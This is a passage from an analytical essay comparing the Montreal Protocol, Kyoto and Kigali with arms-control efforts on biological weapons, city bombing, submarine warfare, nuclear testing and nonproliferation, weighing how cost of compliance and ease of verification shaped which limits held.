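The change earned DuPont less than it had hoped. Instead of waiting for a new chemical, electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and it limited HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes.

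### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Sixty-odd countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent and the Europeans had proposed a freeze. The countries agreed to halve CFC production and use by the end of the 1990s.

The Reagan administration had argued about this position for months. The EPA favored strict limits, while the White House budget office was skeptical. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the lives saved were worth far more than the controls would cost. The table shows the EPA's own estimates, which Sunstein took from Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*, with money in billions of 1985 dollars.

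| Policy | US benefits | US costs | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| The treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Most of the benefit came from preventing cancer. The EPA projected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die by 2165 of skin cancer caused by ozone loss, and that halving CFCs would reduce this to 200,000. It discounted future lives at a low rate. In the asbestos case four years later, judges gave much less weight to benefits that were decades away. A higher discount rate would have shrunk the ozone benefits considerably, but they would still have exceeded the cost, because the benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost.

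Global estimates were less lopsided. Using a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein puts the benefits up to 2060 at about $1.1 trillion and the costs at $235 billion.

The last two columns of the table show why the United States still wanted a treaty. If it acted alone, half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 anyway, because other countries would use more and more CFCs. Americans would gain about 50 years of partial protection. With the treaty, they would keep nearly all of the ozone layer for the same $21 billion.

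### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Sunstein concludes that protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma. The United States stood to gain $1,352 billion by acting alone, so it had no reason to cheat.

This conclusion is convincing for the United States, but less so for some other countries. Sunstein acknowledges that poorer countries did not think the cuts worth making without payment. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many of these countries had less to gain. European governments also saw little reason to move first, though they may have misjudged their interests. Even where governments faced no dilemma, companies did, because a producer that switched alone would have lost its customers to cheaper CFCs.

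Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and on leakage. DuPont itself cited leakage as a reason for the treaty to have as many members as possible. The treaty therefore required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

The five-country example shows how such a rule can work. When three countries restrain themselves, an outsider gets 12 by staying out and would get 6 by joining. If it also loses 7 in trade by staying out, it gets only 5, so it joins. The threat is believable because members that cut off trade with an outsider also stop their own factories from moving there. In Barrett's view, this is how the treaty kept growing past the small size at which a purely voluntary one would stop.

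Members hardly ever had to use the trade rules. The threat may have worked, or countries may have had other reasons to join. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, shortly before the limits on such products took effect. By then substitutes were getting cheaper and poorer countries could get money to switch, so it is hard to say how much the threat achieved by itself.

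### Time and money for poorer countries

China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90 percent of its CFCs. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. If they had filled hundreds of millions of homes with CFC refrigerators, they could have undone the cuts made elsewhere.

The treaty gave poorer countries a delay, letting them increase their use of CFCs up to a fixed level for ten years and then take another ten to halve it. In London in 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 in rich countries and to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching in poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out several billion dollars, and every country in the world has joined the treaty.

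The rule probably overcame competitive pressure in China and India, because other countries paid them to give up chemicals they would otherwise have kept using. It mostly spread to others a change that the United States and DuPont had already decided to make.

Falkner argues that companies' choices helped shape the stricter limits of the 1990s, which are usually explained by regulation forcing companies to invent. DuPont invested heavily in HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, and an industry alliance warned the American government against phasing them out too soon. ICI moved more quickly to HFCs, which contain no chlorine, and European governments other than France's began pressing for early limits on HCFCs. The American and European sides had nearly swapped the positions they held before 1987. Pielke describes technology and rules as driving each other from the start. DuPont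 patented a way to make an HFC as early as 1980, but the prospect of regulation made the patent valuable.

### Checking the air

A country that cheats on a CFC ban leaves evidence in the atmosphere. CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, has no natural source and breaks down slowly at a known rate. If everyone has stopped making it, its concentration should fall predictably.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and his colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, and that the increase probably came from eastern Asia. The next year, researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the rise to two provinces in eastern China. Investigators found Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper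 than the legal alternative. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had dropped back close to their earlier level.

The incident shows that a small factory could gain by cheating even though China had agreed to stop and had accepted money to do so. But verification was unusually easy, since scientists could detect the breach from thousands of miles away without inspecting any factories. They could locate it only because there were monitoring stations downwind. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, warned that the world was losing its ability to track the recovery of the ozone layer.

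### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The latest full scientific assessment dates from 2022, and the next is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026). If countries keep to current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

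The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather, so a single year is little evidence of the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air cold enough for ozone to break down. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak, and would have been one or two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

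Companies may still make some CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, and more of these CFCs escape than scientists had expected. New research suggests that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft burning up in the atmosphere, could delay the ozone layer's full recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

The treaty meets all three criteria for success, including durability. Its cuts have lasted more than thirty years, despite CFC smuggling into the United States in the 1990s and violations by Chinese foam makers.

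### Kyoto

Ten years after Montreal, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed to limit greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The American target was a cut of 7 percent.

Sunstein compares the two treaties by what Americans expected to gain and lose. His Kyoto figures, from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, are in 1990 dollars, and his Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars.

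| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| US benefits from the treaty | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| US benefits from acting alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |
| US costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Limits on poorer countries | Yes, after a delay | None |
| Trade limits on outsiders | Yes | None |
| Substitutes in the late 1980s and 1990s | Close to ready for most uses | Expensive or unavailable for most uses |

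In July 1997, before the Kyoto meeting, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or leave poorer countries without emissions limits. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

The expected benefits were small partly because the treaty left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would lower temperatures in 2100 by only 0.03°C. The costs were very uncertain. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates ranged from $91 billion, if companies could buy emission permits anywhere in the world, to $852 billion, if they couldn't buy any. An industry-funded study predicted a cost of $2,700 a year for each household, which Sunstein calls wildly inflated. An early government analysis had put the rise in the average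 family's energy bill at $70 to $110.

The countries that accepted Kyoto's targets often gave up little. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions when its economic collapse had already cut them by 30 percent, so it had permits to sell. Germany's emissions had dropped after it absorbed East Germany. All 36 countries that stayed in the treaty met their targets, although in 2007 Sunstein had expected most members of the European Union to miss theirs. Nine of the 36 had to buy credits from abroad, and Canada had withdrawn. This record is close to the pattern Downs and colleagues warned about, in which states comply with a treaty because it requires little. Worldwide fossil fuel emissions are now more than 60 percent above their 1990 level.

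### The replies to Sunstein

Daniel Magraw, a lawyer who worked on international environmental policy in the US government from 1992 to 2001, disputes that such calculations decided anything. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, he argues that the effects of climate change were far too uncertain to add up in this way, and that no generally accepted estimate guided policy. He blames Congress's opposition to regulation and the administration's hostility to treaties and ties to the oil industry. His title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001, when a member of his staff asked Bush why he would not sign the protocol. Witnesses differ slightly on the wording, but all recall Bush saying it would not be "cool."

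Sunstein claimed only that a rough sense of the costs and benefits affected senators, not that they read cost-benefit studies. But Magraw's explanation is also partly about costs, because it concerns who would bear them. Maxwell and Briscoe noticed in 1997 that CFCs and fossil fuels differed in this respect. A handful of companies stood to gain from regulating CFCs, and millions of buyers would each pay a little more. With fossil fuels, the costs would fall on a few powerful industries and the benefits would be spread over everyone. DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, but a coal company usually could not sell a substitute for coal. Opposition from domestic industries may therefore explain as much as the fear of foreign rivals does, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect.

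Sunstein suggested bringing China into a worldwide permit system by giving it plenty of permits, some of which it could sell. In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan, who worked at the Congressional Budget Office, reply that this would make the treaty better for China by making it worse for the United States, the country Sunstein wanted to persuade.

They also think Sunstein's figures understate the benefits of cutting emissions, because the underlying estimates treat a small chance of catastrophe as a modest, certain loss. Someone who buys fire insurance would object to the same calculation. Treating catastrophe differently could change the result for Kyoto far more easily than for Montreal, where the benefits far exceeded the costs. But it would not remove the competitive pressure, because the United States still could not prevent the catastrophe alone.

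Europe's record also counts against the idea that the kind of harm determines whether governments regulate. European governments resisted limits on CFCs, which threatened their citizens with cancer, and then led the push to limit greenhouse gases, whose harm was vaguer and more distant. The United States did the reverse. In both cases, the side that expected to pay less supported limits more strongly.

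### When a greenhouse gas was cheap to give up

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are greenhouse gases, and the most common ones trap more than a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase down most HFCs.

The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all of the amendment's members have met their first targets. The treaty's fund has approved plans for 91 poorer countries. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the limits on HFCs will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The US Senate, which had rejected Kyoto's approach 95–0, approved the Kigali agreement 69–27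 in 2022.

HFCs cause the same harm as carbon dioxide, warming that is hard to see, widely spread and will do most of its damage decades from now. But HFCs were much cheaper to give up. American chemical companies already sold substitutes and lobbied for the agreement, and the coolant is a small part of the price of an air conditioner. This is the best evidence in either case that the cost of stopping matters more than how visible, concentrated or physical the harm is.

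Two things limit the comparison. HFCs cause only a small share of warming, so governments were agreeing to much less than a strict limit on carbon dioxide would require. They also used an existing treaty, with its fund and trade rules, that had been created because people feared skin cancer, so physical harm may have helped indirectly.

### Cheap solar power and batteries

In the 1990s fossil fuels had no cheap substitute. Between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 percent, and the price of battery packs fell by even more. In most countries a new solar farm now produces electricity more cheaply than a new coal or gas plant. A country that builds one saves money and gets cleaner air, so it often gains even if nobody else cuts emissions. Pakistan, for example, imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because households and businesses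 wanted to escape high electricity prices. Solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity that year, up from 1 percent in 2015, and more than a fifth of new cars worldwide were electric.

This has changed the comparison with CFCs for only part of the problem. Emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2025. Solar panels and batteries have so far mostly met new demand instead of replacing existing power plants, which are cheap to keep running once built. Steel, cement, long-distance flights and farming still lack cheap, widely available low-emission alternatives. A refrigerator maker could pay ten times as much for coolant because it was a small part of the product's cost, but fuel is a large part of the cost of steel or a flight.

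Cheap substitutes also have not ended opposition from the industries that lose money because of them. The United States ended most of its tax credits for new wind and solar power in a 2025 law. In January 2026 it left, for the second time, the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which each country sets its own emissions target. Concern about free riders doesn't explain either decision well, because solar power would pay for itself in much of the country whatever China did.

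For steel and cement, where acting alone is still expensive, the European Union has adopted something close to Montreal's trade rules. Since January 2026 it has applied a carbon charge to imports of these and a few other goods, to match what its own producers pay for their emissions. Montreal's rules cut off countries that refused to join, while the European charge depends on the emissions from making the product. The charge is lower if the exporter has already paid a carbon price at home, which gives other governments a reason to set one and keep the money themselves.

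## Usefulness and the ability to check, in biological weapons, nuclear weapons and bombing

The European Union can charge importers for carbon-heavy steel, but a state that gives up a weapon usually can't penalize rivals that keep theirs, and may not even know whether they have. Giving up the weapon also reduces the state's security, and that loss is much harder to price than the added cost of a more expensive refrigerant.

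Scharre and Lamberth separate the desirability of arms control from its feasibility. Desirability, or how much states want a limit, depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it kills civilians and soldiers alike, or because it threatens to start a war or upset the social order. A state also has to weigh its wish to have the weapon against its wish to deny it to its enemies.

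Feasibility is whether a limit would hold if states wanted one. It requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, a rule that armies can obey in practice, and some way for each state to see whether the others are obeying it. An agreement is also easier to keep when only a few states have to join.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had most of these advantages. Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France limited the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. Battleships were useful and nobody thought them especially cruel, but all five countries wanted to avoid an expensive arms race. The treaty did not provide for inspections, probably because a country could hardly hide a battleship while building it. The limits lasted 14 years, until Japan, which resented its smaller share, let them expire.

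Scharre and Lamberth built their framework on earlier work by two law professors, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts studied why some weapons resist regulation, while Crootof studied only outright bans.

| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness; how widely armies already use the weapon | Proven usefulness; whether anything else does the same job | Most important factor |
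| Injury | Whether military hospitals can treat the wounds | Unnecessary suffering | Kind of injury |
| Danger to civilians | – | Inability to tell civilians from soldiers | Inability to tell civilians from soldiers |
| Disruption | Threat to the social or military order | – | Threat to the social order or to stability |
| Public opinion | Notoriety | Campaigns and public opinion | – |
| Novelty | Mixed effect | – | – |
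| Clear rule | – | Narrow, well-defined ban | Simple line |
| Earlier rules | – | Existing treaty | Earlier bans on similar weapons |
| Countries | – | How many join, and which | How many must join, and which |
| Ability to comply | – | – | Yes |
| Ability to check | – | – | Yes |

All of them think usefulness matters most. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of nuclear weapons, which are more horrible than chemical weapons by any measure. States have mostly given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, because a nuclear weapon can decide a war.

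The three studies draw on much of the same history, and the latest builds on the other two, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. A weapon can also be useful even if armies don't use it. Police and hunters use expanding bullets because they stop a target more reliably than ordinary bullets and are less likely to pass through and hit someone else, yet armies have mostly obeyed a ban on them since 1899. So a ban on a useful weapon can last, at least when armies have an adequate substitute, such as ordinary bullets.

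### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Biological weapons spread disease-causing microbes or toxins, which are poisons that living things make. The United States began developing them during the Second World War. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a testing ground at Dugway in Utah and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas that loaded germs into bombs and spray tanks. By the late 1960s the army had stocks of anthrax and tularemia, which kill, and of several germs meant to make people too sick to fight.

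The year before Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, nerve gas from an army test at Dugway killed thousands of sheep on nearby land. Foreign governments and American protesters were also condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the whole policy on chemical and biological weapons, and in May the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered one.

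The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to keep the germ weapons. Laird's civilian staff and the president's science advisers saw little need for them. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, a change of wind can spoil an attack, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an enemy from using germs first. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the country would destroy its biological weapons and keep only defensive research. He also promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but kept the chemical stockpile.

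Nixon said publicly that germ weapons were unpredictable and might start worldwide epidemics. In *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American program in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker argues that the army's own trials had disproved this. In tests over the Pacific in the 1960s, a jet sprayed bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. One 32-mile-long cloud stayed infectious for more than 60 miles. The germs in the American arsenal also did not spread from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic.

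Tucker finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that a cheap rival to the atomic bomb was not worth having. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who wrote papers on the subject for Kissinger, a friend from the university, made a similar argument. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls visiting Fort Detrick in 1963, asking an officer why the army made anthrax, and being told that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the problem. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so it was in America's interest to keep weapons of mass killing expensive.

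Tucker thinks the Vietnam War also played a part. Giving up biological weapons may have been a way for the United States to quiet criticism while keeping chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more.

These explanations can be right even if germ weapons are useful, because they require only that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from them and would lose a great deal if dozens of other countries had them. Usefulness therefore has to mean how much a weapon adds to the weapons a country already has. By this measure, the United States was under weak competitive pressure to keep germ weapons, and it gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

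Nixon's announcement did not settle whether to give up toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted to be free to use them, and Kissinger suggested allowing those made chemically, without living organisms. Meselson's paper on the question quoted a *Washington Post* editorial writer, who asked how a president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism." Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. In February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxin weapons. Stigma seems to have decided the matter, though the choice was easy because the Joint Chiefs had no immediate use for toxins.

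### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making, acquiring and keeping the weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, but it does not provide for inspections.

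The biological weapons treaty didn't provide for inspections, partly because the Soviet government had always resisted foreign inspectors. Inspectors would also have had trouble telling a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, because both grow dangerous germs and a small stock can quickly become a large one. The American government could accept a treaty it couldn't check because it had already given up its biological weapons and expected its nuclear arsenal to deter cheating.

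The British draft would have let the United Nations investigate complaints that someone had used germ weapons, but it had no routine inspections of laboratories or factories. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the draft, which makes it sound stronger than it was. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

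### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty, its leaders approved a huge expansion. According to Leitenberg, the program grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat, an officially civilian organization, did some of the work. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents and ways to deliver them. The delivery systems could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

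The program's one visible disaster came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Outsiders could see that people had died of anthrax but couldn't prove where it came from. Meselson, who had at first found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city in the 1990s. The team mapped where the victims had been on one day and showed that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Tracing the harm to its cause took 15 years, even though the harm was fatal and concentrated in one place.

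Western governments learned the scale of the program from the director of one of its main laboratories, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied that it existed, though Politburo records show he knew of it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted it and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let foreign experts into its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this had collapsed by 1996.

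The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the program fully ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Russia has gone back to officially denying that the program existed.

Historians still don't know why the Soviet leaders cheated, but they may have thought the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American germ program, some of them after Nixon had ended the real one. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the false reports had not affected the Soviet decision. But according to the Federation's summary of the book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, they may have strengthened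 an existing Soviet belief. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they would also have risked exposing the Soviet program.

### Has the convention worked?

Scharre and Lamberth call the bans on chemical and biological weapons two of the most successful in history. That is hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's record, since it promised not to have a germ weapons program and then built the largest ever. The Biological Weapons Convention passes the first test in the first section because it is binding. It fails the second for the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States, and the countries that kept their promises, such as Britain and the United States, had mostly ended their programs before the convention existed.

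Tucker defends it by arguing that many more states would probably have tried to build germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. This is plausible but hard to test. No government now openly claims a right to have these weapons, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale since the Second World War, when Japan dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns. Tucker attributes this to a very old revulsion against poison and disease, which makes germ weapons similar to poison gas. The treaty seems to have strengthened the stigma and given states that cheat a reason to hide it, but it provides little evidence that a rule can restrain a state that badly wants a weapon and can conceal it.

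Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried for decades to add verification. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States refused to support a draft agreement on inspections, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the talks as largely stagnant since then. The Bush administration said that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Meselson, who had taken part in the talks, blames the drug companies' trade association, which he says opposed inspections without asking its members. When Meselson later asked Roy Vagelos, who ran the drug company Merck, Vagelos said he would welcome inspections. The price of a drug depends mostly on research, trials and marketing, so an inspector would learn little of commercial value from visiting the factory.

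Chemical makers had more to fear from inspections, because a rival who learned how to make a bulk product slightly more cheaply could take their customers. Even so, Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The companies wanted to protect their industry from harmful rules and improve its reputation.

In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would help enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details of the idea. The treaty has 189 members, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), but still no way to check whether they comply. Since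 2022 a working group has been discussing how to strengthen it, with verification as one of seven subjects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports some progress in August 2026 on a system for reviewing new science, but not on controls over the transfer of materials and technology. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session adopted only a brief procedural report. That left the group five days of talks before it must send its recommendations to a conference in 2027.

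### The bombing of cities

The harm from bombing a city is about as visible, concentrated and physical as harm can be. Everyone can see who did it, and the victims die within hours. Governments condemned the bombing of cities for decades before they did it on a large scale.

German airships and planes bombed Britain in the First World War and killed about 1,400 people. Far more people died at the front, but the bombing frightened the public and impressed military planners. The Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that people under bombardment would soon force their governments to make peace. Hardly anyone thought a city could be defended, and the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through."

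In 1923 legal experts drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have banned bombing to terrorize civilians. The rules allowed attacks on military targets but required a pilot not to attack if he couldn't hit the target without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, however, he could bomb a town if he had good reason to think the troops there were important enough to justify it. Governments never adopted the rules. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34 they discussed giving up bombing altogether, but Britain wanted an exception for policing remote parts of its empire, and negotiators worried that a country could turn its airliners into bombers.

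On September 1, 1939, President Roosevelt asked the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but Germany kept bombing Polish cities. Its excuse was that existing law protected only undefended cities, and Warsaw had defenses. Poland could also do little to retaliate.

Germany and Britain were more careful with each other. Hitler told his air force not to provoke an air war with Britain and kept for himself the right to order terror attacks. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000, and Britain began to bomb industrial targets in German cities. On the night of August 24, 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler promised to wipe out British cities, and within weeks Germany began the bombing of London known as the Blitz.

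Scharre and Lamberth argue that neither government decided that escalation was in its interest, and that accident, anger and each side's belief that it was only retaliating caused it. This explains how restraint ended better than it explains the deliberate policy that followed. In February 1942, eighteen months after the bombs on London, the British air staff ordered its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. It did so partly because British crews couldn't hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study of photographs had found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. By the end of the war, the British air force estimated that it and its allies had destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than 20 German cities.

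Following Schelling, Scharre and Lamberth argue that the same armies did not use gas because "no gas" is a line anyone can recognize, while "bomb only military targets" depends on judgment, aim and luck. Leaders could also lock gas away, but they had to send bombers out every night under junior officers who could get lost. Scharre and Lamberth think that complete bans on a weapon usually last longer than rules on how to use it, and that a complete ban on bombers might have worked.

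It would certainly have been clearer, but no great power would have accepted it, because bombers were too useful against armies, railways and ships. City bombing did not work as Douhet expected. Civilian morale held, and the war did not end quickly. So the main obstacle to a rule was the usefulness of the aircraft, not of killing civilians, although leaders kept hoping that killing civilians would prove useful as well.

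A 1977 treaty on the laws of war bans deliberate attacks on civilians and forbids armies to treat a whole city as one target. Guided weapons have made this rule much easier to obey than the 1923 draft rule was, but Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities show that an army may choose to break it even when able to obey.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to stop an enemy merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A cruiser could do this, but a submarine has no room for another ship's crew and is easy to sink when it surfaces.

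In 1914, German submarines followed the rules at first. But Britain had armed many merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly chasing them. Later it told them to ram submarines too. In February 1915, Germany answered the British blockade by declaring the seas around Britain a war zone, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines only to stop and search ships. Germany accepted, but Britain refused.

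On May 7, 1915, a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. The sinking caused outrage in the United States, and after another sinking and American protest that August, Germany ordered its submarine captains not to attack passenger ships without warning. Attacks on merchant ships dropped for a time, then fluctuated through 1916. In January 1917 Germany resumed sinking ships without warning, because its naval staff calculated that Britain would have to make peace within about five months, before American troops could make a difference. The United States declared war in April. American outrage restrained Germany while it feared American entry into the war more than it valued submarine attacks, and the restraint ended when German commanders thought those attacks could win the war.

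In 1922 Britain, which depended on imported food, proposed to ban submarines, but France and others refused. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 instead repeated that submarines must obey the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow them, but the order lasted only weeks. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now radio a submarine's position to a warship. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the American navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the British and American navies had done the same.

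Stronger feeling against submarines would probably not have saved these rules. A captain who obeyed them risked his boat and crew, and the risk was greater if the enemy armed its merchant ships.

### Nuclear testing in the air and underground

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabitants of nearby islands and on 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Over the next few years scientists measured fallout in milk, soil and bones around the world. In St. Louis, volunteers collected baby teeth so that researchers could test them for strontium-90, a radioactive isotope that the body stores as if it were calcium. Strontium-90 has no significant natural source, so researchers knew that what they found came from nuclear explosions.

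On the scale used for lead, fallout had medium visibility. People couldn't see it in a glass of milk, but scientists could measure it and knew where it came from. It spread over the whole world, and doctors could not say which cancers it had caused. Even so, it became a major public issue, as lead from exhaust had not, probably because parents already feared the bomb.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958. Explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that planes could collect from far away, but an underground test could look like a small earthquake, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. In early 1963 it asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That August, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the three countries settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space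 and under water.

The visible harm then fell quickly. The world's average radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and has since dropped by more than 90 percent, even though France tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. But the superpowers kept improving their weapons by testing underground. By the early 1990s the United States had exploded about 800 devices this way and the Soviet Union about 500, most of them after the treaty.

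The treaty meets all three criteria for success, but it banned only the nuclear tests that had a substitute. Governments could still test underground, which served most of the same purposes without the fallout, much as roll-on deodorants replaced CFC sprays. A ban on underground tests would also have been difficult to verify. Fear of fallout gave governments a reason to negotiate, but what they would lose by stopping and whether they could check compliance seem to have determined how much testing they banned. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it has never taken effect.

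### Why most countries never built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most countries weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb, though many could have built one. About two dozen still have much of what they would need to build one.

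The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five countries that had already tested a bomb to keep their weapons, and required the other members never to acquire any. In return the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament in good faith, with no deadline. Robichaud thinks the treaty was weak at first. India, Pakistan, Israel and several other countries with nuclear ambitions stayed out, and so did France and China until 1992.

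Robichaud credits four things with making it stronger. First, the superpowers promised to defend their allies and in exchange expected them not to build bombs. Second, after India tested a device in 1974, countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed not to export certain items without inspections. Third, the threat of sanctions or attack made trying to build a bomb riskier. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 it and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Fourth, most governments came to see the bomb as something a respectable country doesn't seek, and he thinks this may have mattered most.

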